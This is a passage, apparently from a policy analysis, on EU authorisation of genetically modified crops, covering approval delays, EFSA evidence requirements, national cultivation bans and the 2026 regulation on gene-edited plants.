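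The dispute was about renewing the import authorisation for NK603, a maize that tolerates the herbicide glyphosate. Bayer applied for the renewal in March 2024, and EFSA published a favourable opinion on 20 June 2025. The Standing Committee voted on 14 October and the Appeal Committee on 28 November, but neither delivered an opinion. The Commission renewed the authorisation on 27 February 2026, ten weeks after Parliament had asked it not to.

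In April 2026 the Commission replied to Parliament in its *Follow up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution*. It said that Regulation 1829/2003 requires a decision on every application and that the comitology rules leave the decision to the Commission when the member states reach no majority. It argued that it had stayed within its powers by following these rules. It added that Parliament's right of scrutiny covers only whether the Commission exceeded its powers, so it did not have to justify the decision on other grounds, but it still answered several of Parliament's objections about safety and herbicides.

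The reply is more convincing about who must decide than about what the decision must be. The Commission could also meet a duty to decide by refusing an application, and it is EFSA's opinion that points towards approval. But cultivation applications have also had favourable opinions and no qualified majority against them, so the legal duty cannot explain why the Commission decides on imports within months but leaves the application for maize 1507 undecided for years.

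Parliament's position, that crops without a qualified majority in favour should be refused, would have blocked every import authorisation since 2003, including those for soy, because by the Commission's account no draft has had such a majority in that time. The democratic argument for refusal is strongest where most states vote against, as with cotton GHB119. But the Commission says import votes typically have more states in favour than against, and in those cases a refusal would have had even less support than an approval.

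Neither side has changed its position. The Commission renewed the authorisation of another maize, NK603 × T25, on 29 June 2026, and Parliament objected by 460 votes to 189, as the European Parliament's *Resolution on the Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/1417* (2026) records. The same maize was one of the two that the Appeal Committee voted on in November 2015.

### Two failed attempts at reform

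The European Commission has twice proposed a way to end the deadlock. In April 2015, it proposed allowing each member state to restrict or ban the use of an authorised genetically modified food or feed on its own territory, for reasons other than safety. A similar right to opt out of cultivation had just become law. The Commission argued that the proposal would let governments act on national concerns that the EU procedure could not take into account. It left the voting rules unchanged, as it saw no justification for giving GMOs different rules from other policy areas.

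The plan was harder to apply to imports than to cultivation because food and feed move freely between EU countries, and a country that banned a product would have had to justify the restriction case by case under single market rules. Parliament rejected the proposal in October 2015, and it never became law.

On 14 February 2017 the European Commission proposed changing the voting rules. It said that the comitology system worked in general but had problems in a limited number of cases, notably GMOs. The main change was to count only votes for and against in the Appeal Committee, provided that at least half the states took part. Abstaining would then no longer have the same effect as voting against. The Commission also wanted to publish how each state voted, so that governments would have to answer for their positions.

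The new count would not always have produced a decision. Without the abstentions, the January 2017 vote on MON810 would have had 22 states, ten for and twelve against. The supporters would have had 45% of those states and 60.5% of their population, short of the required 55% and 65%. The opponents would have had 54.5% of the states and 39.5% of the population. The change would have brought the supporters closer to the population threshold, but the result would again have been "no opinion".

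Parliament adopted amendments and referred the proposal to negotiations with the governments, according to a European Parliament summary. The Greens had already complained that the Council was not working on it. The proposal would have required governments to give up the option of abstaining without consequences, and they never agreed to it. The Commission decided to withdraw it on 16 July 2025 and published the withdrawal on 6 October. Ten weeks later, in its resolution on NK603, Parliament called on the Commission to propose reforming the procedure "without delay".

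## How long approval takes and how much evidence it demands

Voting accounts for less of an applicant's wait than the disputes over it suggest. In *Trends in approval times for genetically engineered crops*, Smart, Blum and Wesseler (2017) tracked crops through the EU and US approval systems up to the end of 2015. Approval took an average of 1,763 days in the EU, or almost five years. In the United States it took an average of 1,321 days for crops that entered the system before 1998 and 2,467 days for those that entered later. Taken at face value, the later US figure means the EU was faster.

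### Two clocks

The American clock starts when a developer first asks the Department of Agriculture for permission to plant a field trial. The developer then spends years growing the crop and collecting data before it petitions the department to release the crop from regulation. The European clock starts when a company hands a finished dossier to a national authority. By then the trials are over, and some of the data come from the trials behind the American petition. Smart (2022), in *Analyzing Regulatory-induced Economic Challenges on the Adoption of Transgenic Crops*, a doctoral thesis that reprints the study, gives the average for each step:

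| System | Step | Mean days |
|---|---|---|
| EU, 1996–2015 | National authority | 263 |
| | Risk assessment | 929 |
| | Commission and votes | 594 |
| | Whole process | 1,763 |
| US, before 1998 | Field trials | 1,110 |
| | Review of the petition | 210 |
| | Whole process | 1,321 |
| US, 1998–2015 | Field trials | 1,614 |
| | Review of the petition | 889 |
| | Whole process | 2,467 |

The steps do not add up exactly to the totals because the number of crops differs from step to step.

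Smart and his co-authors declined to compare the totals because they thought doing so would be "theoretically flawed". The totals have different starting points, and American applications almost always cover growing the crop, while 97% of the European ones did not. They did compare the two most similar steps, the American petition review and the European risk assessment, for 26 events that went through both. The American step took 686 days on average and the European one 995.

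The United States had already approved all 26 events, and the European applications covered only import or use as food and feed, so EFSA had a narrower task. It still took ten months longer. The crop then had to go through the committees, a stage the American system doesn't have. Europe is therefore slower after a finished dossier is submitted, but the totals cannot show this.

American reviews have slowed down as well. The average time to review a petition more than quadrupled after 1998, and an internal inquiry found that competing demands on staff were a probable cause, so long reviews are not proof of European-style politics. The Breakthrough Institute's *Some Biotechnology Product Reviews Have Gotten Faster, Despite Changing Regulations* counts 30 petitions that the US Department of Agriculture finished reviewing between 2015 and 2025. The department missed its 180-day deadline on all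 of them and finished only eight within 360 days.

The European averages also leave out the worst cases, because they include only applications that the Commission eventually decided. The undecided application to grow maize 1507, for example, is not counted. The averages therefore describe the wait for an import authorisation reasonably well but provide almost no information about cultivation.

### Where the European time goes

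By Smart's averages, the risk assessment takes about half the time and the political step a third. Most of the wait for soybean MON 94637 also came before EFSA's opinion. *Reimagining Regulation for Accelerated Progress* (2026), a report by the Brussels think tank Re-Imagine Europa, claims, contrary to this evidence, that the committee procedure usually takes longer than the risk assessment.

The political step used to be slower. Three trade associations, for feed makers, grain traders and biotech companies, complained to the European Ombudsman about delays to 20 applications between September 2012 and September 2014. The Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, found the delays unjustified, according to FeedNavigator's *EU Ombudsman reprimands Commission over GM food and feed approval delays* (2016). Pig World reports that the Commission missed its three-month deadline for sending drafts to the Standing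 Committee, then took too long to decide after the Appeal Committee delivered no opinion. O'Reilly called both failures maladministration. She found it hard to see why the Commission needed another three and a half months when the substantive work was presumably done, in a passage quoted in The Parliament Magazine's *Maladministration on GMOs by the EU Commission Distorting Markets*.

In Smart's regressions, the political step got 7–8% shorter each year, and recent cases fit that trend. The Commission authorised MON 94637 just over seven months after EFSA published its opinion and renewed the authorisation of NK603 maize in just over eight, compared with an average of more than 19 months up to 2015.

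Time at the risk assessment stage moved in the opposite direction, by about 7% a year in Smart's simpler models, but the trend is not statistically significant once the model accounts for crop type. The newer figures come from industry. AgroPages' *Increasing timelines for risk assessment of GMOs in EFSA* puts the average risk assessment time at less than two years in 2006 and more than five in 2014. *The EU's GM crop conundrum* (Garcia-Alonso, Novillo and colleagues, 2022) looked at applications from 2011 to 2021 and found that an EFSA opinion took almost five years and authorisation took up to another year. Five of the six authors worked for seed companies or their trade association, and the sixth was a consultant to the association. They left out some cases with long delays that they thought had other causes.

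*Challenges and opportunities in the regulatory landscape of genetically modified crops* (Garcia-Alonso, Alcalde and colleagues, 2025), which shares many authors with the 2022 paper, puts the average at four years. It cites the 2022 paper for this figure and does not explain the difference. The industry's numbers narrow the average only to about four to six years, and they do not show whether the wait is still growing. MON 94637, a soybean with insect resistance only, shows that a simple application can now get through in less than two and a half years.

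### How six months turn into several years

EFSA is supposed to deliver its opinion within six months of declaring an application complete, but the check for completeness can itself take months. *Assessment of genetically modified oilseed rape 73496 for food and feed uses* records that EFSA received the application on 24 May 2012 and declared it complete on 4 December. The check took almost four months for a soybean that Syngenta submitted in 2025, according to *Assessment of genetically modified soybean DAS‐44406 × FG72 (dossier GMFF‐2025‐34192)*. Garcia-Alonso and colleagues (2022) report that it took 15 months or more for some applications.

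EFSA "stops the clock" whenever it asks the applicant for more data (EFSA, 2026). The applicant gets a deadline and can ask for extensions, but EFSA grants a third only for reasons beyond the applicant's control. EFSA then has 15 working days to check that the reply is complete, and it can send a follow-up request. The clock restarts from the date of the complete reply. If the applicant never replies, EFSA finishes the opinion with the data it has, and the applicant can withdraw and apply again later.

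In 2024 the clock was stopped on most of the applications EFSA was assessing (EFSA, 2024). It was stopped on all ten of the older ones, which were filed before new transparency rules applied. EFSA was waiting for information on seven of these. The other three were on hold because EFSA assesses a stack only after it has assessed each of its events separately. The clock was running on about three of nine newer applications.

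Some of the stops concerned questions from the EU's reference laboratory, which checks the method for detecting the crop. The trade association CropLife Europe (2021) had asked EFSA not to let such questions delay a safety opinion.

Smart and his co-authors did not subtract the stops, because a company loses the same market whether EFSA is assessing its application or waiting for its reply. Their 929 days therefore include the time companies spent replying. The share of time spent on replies is unclear for crops, but EFSA also assesses "novel foods", such as new ingredients. NutraIngredients' *Long delays in novel food approvals put Europe at risk* (2025) reports that applicants' replies took up 47% of the evaluation time for these foods, averaging 130 days per request.

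When a company takes a year to run a new trial that EFSA requested, blame for the delay depends on whether EFSA needed the trial to judge the crop. If it did, EFSA was being careful, and the delay would pass the WTO panel's test of reasonable time. If the trial was unnecessary, EFSA caused the delay, even though the time isn't counted in its review because the clock stops while it waits for the company.

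### From guidance to law

EFSA issued guidance on statistical methods in 2010 and on the whole assessment of food and feed in 2011. Applicants can normally argue for a method other than the one in guidance, but in April 2013 the Commission made much of this guidance binding in Implementing Regulation 503/2013. The regulation also added a requirement that EFSA had not wanted. EFSA continued to issue guidance, including on feeding studies in 2014 and on field characteristics in 2015.

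The rules on crop composition show how much testing this involves. To find out whether the inserted gene has changed the plant in unexpected ways, the applicant grows it next to its conventional counterpart and measures nutrients and other substances in both. Garcia-Alonso and colleagues work out the minimum for maize in their 2025 paper:

5 plant lines × 4 plots × 8 sites × 80 substances = 12,800 measurements

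The five lines are the modified maize, its counterpart and three ordinary varieties for comparison. In a typical study for other countries, they say, a company grows only the first two, at four sites:

2 plant lines × 4 plots × 4 sites × 80 substances = 2,560 measurements

The scientific reason for the bigger trial is that a small one can easily miss a real difference. But a large trial can also find differences that do not matter, so EFSA asks both whether the maize differs from its counterpart and whether it stays within the range of ordinary varieties grown in the same fields. The industry authors reply that a public database already shows how much ordinary varieties vary. Their more telling complaint is that EFSA rejects a data set with missing plots even if extra plots elsewhere give the trial more statistical power than the law requires.

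The Commission added a requirement for a feeding study on every new single event. Laboratory staff feed the crop to rats for 90 days and examine their growth, blood and organs. According to Garcia-Alonso and colleagues, EFSA advised that such a study made sense only where earlier tests had pointed to a possible hazard. The regulation requires the study even when those tests have not pointed to one.

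Applicants can ask for an exemption, but both industry papers say that EFSA hardly ever grants one. Their main example is maize 1507. Its developer had done a 90-day study that followed international guidelines, and EFSA had accepted it, first for the maize itself and then for several stacks. When companies applied for more stacks containing the same maize in 2015, EFSA asked for a new rat study because the old one did not follow its 2014 guidance, and it refused an exemption. The maize had not changed, and neither paper mentions any new sign of harm.

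### The Séralini affair

In September 2012, while the regulation was still a draft, the French biologist Gilles-Éric Séralini and his colleagues published a two-year rat study in the journal *Food and Chemical Toxicology*. They fed rats NK603 maize, some of it sprayed with the glyphosate weedkiller Roundup, and gave other rats Roundup in their drinking water. They reported more tumours and earlier deaths among these rats than in the control group. Photographs of rats with huge tumours appeared in newspapers around the world.

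The study used 200 rats in groups of ten. Their strain often develops tumours in old age regardless of diet, so chance alone could produce large differences between such small groups. The reported harm also did not rise consistently with the dose. EFSA concluded in November 2012 that the study's design, analysis and reporting were inadequate.

The journal retracted the paper a year later. Its editor had found no fraud but judged the results inconclusive. Séralini's supporters objected that inconclusive results are not a usual ground for retraction. That is a fair criticism of the journal, but it does not make the results more conclusive. Another journal republished the study in 2014.

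The plan for compulsory rat studies predates this affair. In June 2012, three months before the paper appeared, the animal welfare group Eurogroup for Animals was already asking the Commission and the member states to reconsider compulsory 90-day trials in the draft rules, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Obligatory animal tests for GM food and feed totally unnecessary* (2012). The uproar may have made the requirement harder to drop before the Commission adopted the regulation in April 2013. The requirement remained in place after the paper was retracted seven months later.

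### What the public feeding studies found

In *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 503/2013* (2013), the European Commission promised to review the requirement by 30 June 2016 and said it would monitor the results of one research project, GRACE, in particular. GRACE was one of three publicly funded projects that examined whether long or routine feeding studies are worth doing.

The EU-funded GRACE project fed rats MON810 maize as up to a third of their diet in two 90-day trials, which used different varieties carrying the same event, and one year-long trial. The researchers found no adverse effects. Christoph Then of the campaign group Testbiotech complained that some of the people involved had conflicts of interest. The European Ombudsman (2016) found no maladministration by the Commission but suggested improvements.

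G-TwYST, also funded by the EU, tested NK603, the maize in Séralini's study, grown with and without Roundup. It ran two 90-day trials in rats and a two-year study of chronic toxicity and cancer. Maize made up to 33% of the rats' diet in the two-year study and up to 50% in one of the 90-day trials. The two-year study had much larger groups than Séralini's and found no adverse effects from the maize.

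Researchers in the French project GMO90+ fed rats both kinds of maize for six months. Besides the usual examinations, they measured gene activity and large numbers of small molecules in the rats' bodies to look for early signs of harm that a standard study would miss. They found no biologically meaningful effects.

In a 2018 statement quoted by Garcia-Alonso and colleagues, the GRACE and G-TwYST projects jointly concluded that there was no need to continue requiring untargeted animal studies for every new genetically modified plant. The Commission kept the requirement, and Re-Imagine Europa still described it as mandatory in March 2026.

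The three projects provide good evidence about MON810 and NK603 but weaker evidence about the value of the feeding test, because both crops had already passed every earlier assessment. Rats fed harmless maize would stay healthy whether or not the test could detect harm. Checking the test's sensitivity would require feeding rats a crop with a known but hard-to-detect defect, which none of the projects did.

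The better argument against routine feeding studies is that the dose cannot be raised far enough. Toxicologists can give rats a hundred times the amount of a chemical that people are exposed to, but they cannot feed a rat a hundred times its normal amount of maize. A study of whole food can therefore detect only fairly strong effects, and chemical analysis should usually find the cause of those first.

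### The case for more data

Critics of EFSA, including Testbiotech and the majority in the European Parliament, think it requires too little evidence. One of their concerns is stacked crops, which now make up most genetically modified crops grown worldwide. They worry that two insecticidal proteins that are harmless separately might be harmful together. The compulsory rat feeding studies test only the single events.

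Garcia-Alonso and colleagues reply that nobody has identified or reported a harmful interaction between events in a stack. American, Canadian and Australian authorities require no separate food approval for stacks of approved events, and Argentine and Brazilian authorities ask for extra data only if they have a specific reason to expect an interaction. The case against separate approval has grown stronger over time, partly because the European rules have led EFSA to review many stacks in detail, so the lack of reported interactions does not simply mean that nobody looked. That record also makes it harder to justify treating the next combination of familiar events almost as a new crop. Re-Imagine Europa estimates that dropping the separate approval could save two or three years.

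Herbicide residues are a better argument for further testing. People and animals that eat a herbicide-tolerant crop may take in weedkiller residues together with the new protein. The EU regulates the residues separately, under its pesticide laws, and critics object that the two are eaten together. The G-TwYST and GMO90+ studies partly addressed this objection by feeding rats sprayed maize. But they tested one maize and one herbicide, while soybean MON 94313 tolerates four kinds of herbicide. Their results cannot be assumed to apply to mixtures that have not been tested in rats.

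The critics also argue that 90 days, a small part of a rat's life, is too short to reveal cancer or other slow diseases. Two years would be long enough, and G-TwYST found no such effects in that time. Two-year studies of every crop would add years to the wait and still miss rare effects unless they used far more animals. Testing for long-term harm makes more sense when something about the new protein gives a reason to suspect it.

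### What the evidence costs

In a study for the industry federation CropLife International, the consultancy Phillips McDougall estimated that bringing a new genetically modified crop to market cost an average of $136 million in 2008–2012. About $35 million of this went on regulation, split equally between safety studies and registration and regulatory staff, according to the figures in Smart. A later estimate for 2017–2022, reported by the Breakthrough Institute and based on data from the four largest biotech companies, was $115 million, of which about $44 million (38%) went on regulation. Both estimates cover approvals in several countries, so Europe accounts for only part of the cost.

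The biotech association EuropaBio estimated in 2019 that getting a crop approved for food and feed in the EU alone cost between €11 million and €16.7 million. In its impact assessment for the new rules on gene-edited plants, the European Commission gave a figure close to the lower end, expecting breeders to save about €10–11 million for each plant that needed only a notification instead of an authorisation. The savings would come from dropping the risk assessment data, the detection method and the monitoring after approval.

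In 2007, the academic economists Kalaitzandonakes and colleagues, whom Smart cites, put the cost lower, at $7.1 million to $15.4 million for insect-resistant maize and slightly less for herbicide-tolerant maize. The estimates differ partly because they count different things. All the estimates are also open to doubt because only the companies know what they spent, and companies that want lighter rules have a reason to overstate it. The exact cost is therefore uncertain, but it is at least several million dollars for each crop. A company that sells soy worldwide can afford that far more easily than a university that has developed a virus-resistant plum.

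### Why the demands grew

The compulsory rat study is the clearest case of a requirement with a political origin. Garcia-Alonso and colleagues, who represent industry and so have a motive for saying this, write that the Commission hoped stricter rules would increase member states' trust in EFSA's assessments and make them more willing to vote for approval. The sequence of events supports their account. EFSA had advised against the requirement, no new finding of harm had prompted it, and the Commission kept it after the projects it had funded recommended dropping it.

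Other demands have a stronger scientific basis. EFSA's experts designed the large field trials before the Commission made them a legal requirement. No harmful crop had prompted this, but a regulator need not wait for an injury before improving a weak test. Some guidance responds to new kinds of plants, such as EFSA's 2025 advice on crops that silence genes with small pieces of RNA. Applicants must now check whether the RNA could also silence genes it is not meant to affect, a risk that crops making an insecticidal protein do not normally pose.

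Many smaller requests fall between these cases, and their motives are hard to establish. Garcia-Alonso and colleagues suspect that new members of EFSA's expert panel ask for data that interest them as researchers, but their only evidence is developers' impressions. AgroPages points out that assessment times rose as EFSA published more guidance, but companies were also submitting more complicated stacks in those years, and that alone could have slowed EFSA down.

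If the Commission wanted the 90-day rat studies to win votes, they have failed, since the votes still end in "no opinion". Governments that withhold support for political reasons do not change their votes because of a rat study.

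## National cultivation bans and two attempts to get round the deadlock

Besides asking for more safety data, the EU tried two other ways round the deadlock. In 2015 it let member states ban the cultivation of an authorised crop on their territory, and in 2026 it took many gene-edited plants out of the authorisation system. The 2015 reform grew out of bans that governments had already been imposing on authorised crops for years, on weak legal grounds.

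### Bans under the safeguard clauses

Directives 90/220 and 2001/18 both contain a safeguard clause. If a government learns of a possible risk after a crop is authorised, it may provisionally ban the crop on its territory. It must send its evidence to the Commission, and the EU then decides through the committees whether the ban may stay. Austria banned MON810 maize in 1999, Hungary in 2005, France in 2008 and Germany in 2009.

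The Commission asked EFSA to examine the evidence behind such bans. Hungary argued that pollen from MON810 could harm the caterpillars of protected butterflies. EFSA reviewed files from Austria, France, Greece and Hungary, among others, and found nothing in them that changed its assessment. EFSA was checking its own earlier opinions, which is a fair objection to its conclusion, but the WTO panel had no such stake and had also found that no risk assessment supported the earlier national bans.

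The bans survived because other governments voted to keep them. Although governments could not agree on whether to approve a crop, they easily agreed that a state should control cultivation on its own territory. In June 2005 environment ministers rejected, by a qualified majority, the Commission's proposals to lift eight bans in five countries. In March 2009, 22 of the 27 governments voted against making Austria and Hungary lift their bans on MON810.

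The Court of Justice was stricter in the case of Giorgio Fidenato, a farmer in north-eastern Italy. Prosecutors charged him after he planted MON810 in defiance of an Italian decree of July 2013. Italy had asked the Commission for an emergency ban, citing studies by two national research institutes. EFSA found in September 2013 that the studies contained no new evidence to justify one, but Italy kept its decree.

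In September 2017, the Court ruled in case C-111/16 that a government cannot impose an emergency ban on an authorised genetically modified product based on the precautionary principle alone. Article 34 of Regulation 1829/2003 allows such a ban only if the product is evidently likely to pose a serious risk to health or the environment. The Court reasoned that an authorised crop has already gone through a full scientific assessment, so general uncertainty does not justify a later ban. The government must also ask the Commission to act first, and it may keep its own measure only until the EU has decided.

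### The right to opt out

By the time of that ruling, governments had an easier way to ban the cultivation of a crop. Directive 2015/412, in force since April 2015, lets them do so without claiming that the crop is dangerous.

While an application is pending, a government can ask the company, through the Commission and without giving a reason, to leave its territory out of the authorisation. If the company does not object within 30 days, the exclusion takes effect. If the company objects, or the government did not ask in time, the government can still ban the crop after authorisation, but it must give a reason. The directive lists environmental policy, town and country planning, land use, socio-economic effects, keeping GMOs out of other products, farm policy and public policy. Public policy cannot be the only ground, and none of the reasons may contradict EFSA's assessment of environmental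 risk.

For crops that the EU had already authorised or was still considering, governments had until 3 October 2015 to ask for an exclusion without giving reasons. Seventeen states excluded their whole territory: Austria, Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Denmark, France, Germany, Greece, Hungary, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Malta, the Netherlands, Poland and Slovenia. Belgium excluded Wallonia, and Britain excluded Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The five countries whose farmers were growing MON810 at the time (Spain, Portugal, Czechia, Romania and Slovakia) did not ask for an exclusion.

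Italy's new ban also ended up in court after a farmer planted MON810. The judges upheld it on 5 February 2026, as the Court of Justice of the EU's press release *Member States may under certain conditions prohibit the cultivation of genetically modified* (2026) explains. The company holding the authorisation had tacitly agreed to the exclusion, so the ban did not interfere with its freedom to do business. The ban also did not restrict trade, since anyone in Italy could still import and buy products made from the maize. Only the company's consent mattered, so a farmer who wants to plant the crop has no say in the exclusion.

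### The votes of 2017

If governments had blocked approvals only to keep crops off their own fields, the opt-out should have left them free to vote for approval. A government that had already excluded a crop would have had no reason to stop Spain from growing it.

Maize 1507 is the best before-and-after comparison. Governments had opposed it by 19 to 5 in February 2014. New papers on the environmental effects of Bt maize were then published, and EFSA concluded in two 2016 opinions that the papers gave no reason to revise its advice. The Commission put the maize to the Standing Committee again on 27 January 2017. CAP Reform's *GMO decision-making and the potential impact of Brexit* (2017), a blog post by the agricultural economist Alan Matthews, reports that eight states voted for it and 13 against, which leaves seven abstaining. The result was again "no opinion". The committee also failed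 to reach a majority on Bt11, another insect-resistant maize, and on renewing the authorisation of MON810.

Seven of the 19 opponents of 2014 had softened. Italy, Lithuania, the Netherlands and Romania now voted in favour, and Croatia, Malta and Slovakia abstained. CAP Reform concludes that the opt-out had partly worked. But two of the seven, Romania and Slovakia, had not opted out. Sorting the 19 opponents by whether they had used the new right gives this picture:

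| Opponents of maize 1507 in 2014 | Number | For in 2017 | Abstaining in 2017 | Still against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opted out for their whole territory | 16 | 3 | 2 | 11 |
| Did not opt out | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Five of the 16 states that had opted out softened their position, as did two of the three that had not. With only three states in the second group, this comparison cannot rule out that opting out had an effect, but it does not support the claim that it did. The states also chose whether to opt out, and the most determined opponents were the most likely to do so. The 2014 count also recorded voting intentions in an informal vote, and since then EFSA had issued new opinions and several countries had changed governments. Sweden moved from support to opposition after the Greens had joined its government.

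Opposition had grown by 27 March 2017, when the Commission took all three crops to the Appeal Committee. European Biotechnology's *EU nations go on blocking GM crops* reports that a majority of states, meaning at least 15, voted against maize 1507 and Bt11. In January, 13 had voted against maize 1507. The opponents still fell short of a qualified majority, and the vote on MON810 did not produce one either. The trade magazine concluded that the opt-out had not sped up approvals as intended.

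The Commission could have adopted its drafts after that vote, as it routinely does for imports. More than nine years later, it has not authorised maize 1507 or Bt11 for cultivation, and it has not decided on MON810.

### Why the opt-out did not free the votes

The result suggests that governments cared about more than their own fields. The import votes were already evidence of this, since many governments withhold support for importing crops that nobody has asked to grow in Europe.

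Governments may have doubted that their exclusions would survive a court challenge. The opt-out was still untested in 2017, and judges confirmed it only nine years later. But the companies had already let the exclusions of all three crops stand, so the remaining legal risk was a challenge from a farmer like Fidenato. Legal doubt may explain some of the governments' caution, but it does not explain why at least two more of them opposed maize 1507 in March than in January, since the law had not changed in between.

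Governments that sincerely objected to the crops would also have voted this way. A government that thinks Bt maize harms butterflies has reason to oppose growing it in Spain as well as at home, and pollen and seed can cross borders. EFSA's opinions are evidence against the objection, but they don't show whether ministers believed it.

Domestic politics would explain the record at least as well. A minister who has just declared the country free of genetically modified crops gains little at home by voting to let other countries grow them, and gives campaigners something to attack. The opt-out let ministers keep the crop out of their own countries, but they were still publicly responsible for how they voted. On this explanation, the reform failed because voting in favour remained as politically risky as before. As with the import votes, the record does not show whether ministers had this motive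 or sincerely objected.

The opt-out did at least give governments a lawful way to impose the cultivation bans they had been imposing under the safeguard clauses, and they no longer had to present political decisions as scientific ones. It also shrank the market for any crop approved later, which gives companies even less reason to apply.

### The 2018 ruling on gene editing

The second attempt began with a court case about the definition of a GMO. For decades, breeders have used radiation and chemicals to cause random mutations in plants, then selected the useful ones. Directive 2001/18 exempts plants made in this way from the authorisation procedure. New genomic techniques (NGTs), such as gene editing, can make similar changes at chosen places in the genome. The French farmers' union Confédération paysanne and others brought case C-528/16, and on 25 July 2018 the Court of Justice ruled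 that the exemption did not cover techniques that had appeared or mostly developed since the directive was adopted.

As a result, the full procedure applied to a wheat plant with one deliberately changed letter of DNA, but not to one with thousands of random mutations caused by radiation. The Court was interpreting the text of a 2001 law and did not find that gene-edited plants were more dangerous.

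The law was also difficult to enforce. If breeding and gene editing produce the same DNA sequence, no laboratory test can show which method was used. The Commission concluded in an April 2021 study that the GMO rules were not fit for gene-edited plants, and it proposed a new law on 5 July 2023.

Parliament and the governments took almost two and a half years to agree on a text. They reached a provisional deal on 3 December 2025, and national representatives voted on it on 19 December, according to the Government of Slovenia's *Slovenia not in favour of the agreement on the proposal* (2025). Managing IP's *EU provisionally approves framework for new genomic technique plants from 2028*, a sponsored article in a legal magazine, reports that 18 states representing about 66% of the EU's population backed the deal. That was three more states than required but only about one percentage point above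 the population threshold, so the loss of one medium-sized supporter would have defeated it.

The Council adopted the text on 21 April 2026. Parliament approved it on 17 June by 431 votes to 201, with 29 abstentions, as Food Ingredients First's *NGT update* (2026) records. The EU published it in the Official Journal on 26 June as Regulation 2026/1388. According to the European Commission, it entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028. The old rules cover gene-edited plants until then.

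### NGT-1 and NGT-2

The new law divides gene-edited plants into two categories. NGT-1 plants are those that could also have arisen in nature or through conventional breeding, and the GMO rules will not apply to them. All other plants covered by the law are NGT-2 and stay under the GMO rules, some of which are relaxed for them.

An annex to the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) sets the limits of NGT-1. A developer may delete any amount of DNA, but may replace or insert no more than 20 letters at one place. A longer sequence is allowed if it comes from the breeders' gene pool, meaning the species itself and relatives that breeders can cross it with, and either does not interrupt one of the plant's own genes or creates a combination that already occurs in the gene pool. The part of a gene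 that codes for a protein may carry at most three of the small changes. The plant may carry no more than 20 changes per set of chromosomes, which would allow 40 in maize, with two sets, and 120 in bread wheat, with six.

A potato with a disease-resistance gene copied whole from a wild potato could be NGT-1 if the insertion left the other genes intact. An oilseed rape edited to survive a herbicide would be NGT-2 even if the developer had changed only one letter of its DNA, because the law excludes herbicide-tolerant plants from NGT-1. The law also excludes plants intended to make a known insecticidal substance. Parliament asked for both exclusions, according to EUbusiness' *Euro-Parliament gives final go-ahead to new GMO techniques for plants* (2026).

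The regulation justifies the exclusion on the grounds that herbicide-tolerant crops can lead to resistant weeds and heavier spraying, and that insecticidal plants can harm pollinators. These are real concerns about farming, but the regulation also states that the herbicide problem arises "regardless of the breeding technique", and a conventionally bred plant with the same tolerance needs no GMO authorisation. The exclusion is therefore hard to defend as a judgement about gene editing, and easier to understand as a concession that made the law acceptable to more members of Parliament.

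Before selling an NGT-1 plant, a developer must have an authority verify that it meets the criteria. National authorities do this for field trials, and the EU takes over only if the Commission or another member state raises a reasoned objection. Developers who want to sell a plant without field trials first apply at EU level. The plant doesn't need an environmental risk assessment as a GMO, but food whose composition has changed significantly still needs a safety assessment under the novel food rules.

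NGT-2 plants still need an EFSA assessment and an authorisation. The European Commission's *Implementation Strategy for Regulation (EU) 2026/1388* lists how the process becomes easier: an assessment fitted to the plant, possible exemption from monitoring, more flexible requirements for detection methods, and authorisations that last indefinitely after the first renewal. Member states can still ban the cultivation of NGT-2 crops but not of NGT-1 crops, so the second reform removes the power to ban NGT-1 crops that the first reform gave states.

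### What organic growers and environmental groups object to

The organic sector won part of what it wanted. Organic farmers may not use any NGT plants, suppliers must label NGT-1 seed, and a public database will list the plants. But food made from NGT-1 plants will carry no label, and the law requires no buffer zones or public register of fields. German breeders and farmers argue that mixing with NGT crops is therefore inevitable and threatens their business, according to GMWatch's *Lawsuit filed with European Court of Justice against new genetic engineering regulation*. Organic farmers will not lose their certification over unavoidable traces, but this does not help farmers whose customers will not accept traces. Seed labels could support a paper trail through the supply chain, but organic and other GMO-free producers would have to organise and pay for it.

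Patents worry the organic sector even more. Its umbrella group, IFOAM Organics Europe, told Food Ingredients First that patents could limit breeders' access to plants and concentrate control of the food system. Parliament rejected amendments to curb seed patents. Instead, developers must disclose the patents they know of, and the Commission must assess the effects, starting a year after NGT products reach the market. The concern is reasonable, but it is about market power, which a longer safety assessment would not address.

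Environmental groups dispute the line between the categories. Testbiotech's *Carte blanche for a disruptive technology?* (2026) calls the limit of 20 changes arbitrary and says that more than 90% of NGT plants could reach the market without a compulsory environmental risk assessment. The group also points out that the law covers wild species, which can spread. The number of changes is a poor guide to their effect, since one deletion can alter a plant more than 20 harmless edits. But this is also true of random mutation, which the EU has long exempted. The objection supports examining risky traits, whatever method produced them, more than it supports assessing every edited plant. It is strongest for wild plants, which have no farmer to control them and no long history of safe cultivation.

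### The court challenges

Slovakia's government decided on 2 September 2026 to challenge the law. Prime Minister Robert Fico said there was no evidence that the plants were harmless, according to the news agency TASR's report *Premiér*. GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* lists the case as C-1034/26 before the Court of Justice. The organic breeding association Dottenfelder Bio-Saat and others have brought a separate action, T-622/26, before the General Court.

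The consumer group SAFE (2026), which supports Slovakia, says the country argues that GMO rules must apply to all NGTs because the Court ruled in 2018 that they are all GMOs. This argument looks weak because the ruling interpreted the 2001 directive, which Parliament and the Council can change. The new law even defines an NGT plant as a genetically modified plant before exempting NGT-1 from the GMO rules. The German plaintiffs instead rely on property rights, freedom of enterprise and the precautionary principle, which lawmakers cannot simply amend. But private parties, unlike member states such as Slovakia, must show that a law affects them directly and individually, a threshold the plaintiffs' own lawyer calls high.

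Scientific bodies and industry groups are divided too. The Slovak Academy of Science backed the regulation, and a group of critical scientists attacked the academy for this in ENSSER's *Slovak Academy of Science ignores science to support NGT Regulation*. In Austria, the GMO-free food sector's statement, ARGE Gentechnik-frei's *Slowakei klagt gegen EU-NGT-Verordnung* (2026), urges the government to join Slovakia's side. The legal actions do not suspend the regulation, and preparations for 2028 continue.

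### A correction or an exemption

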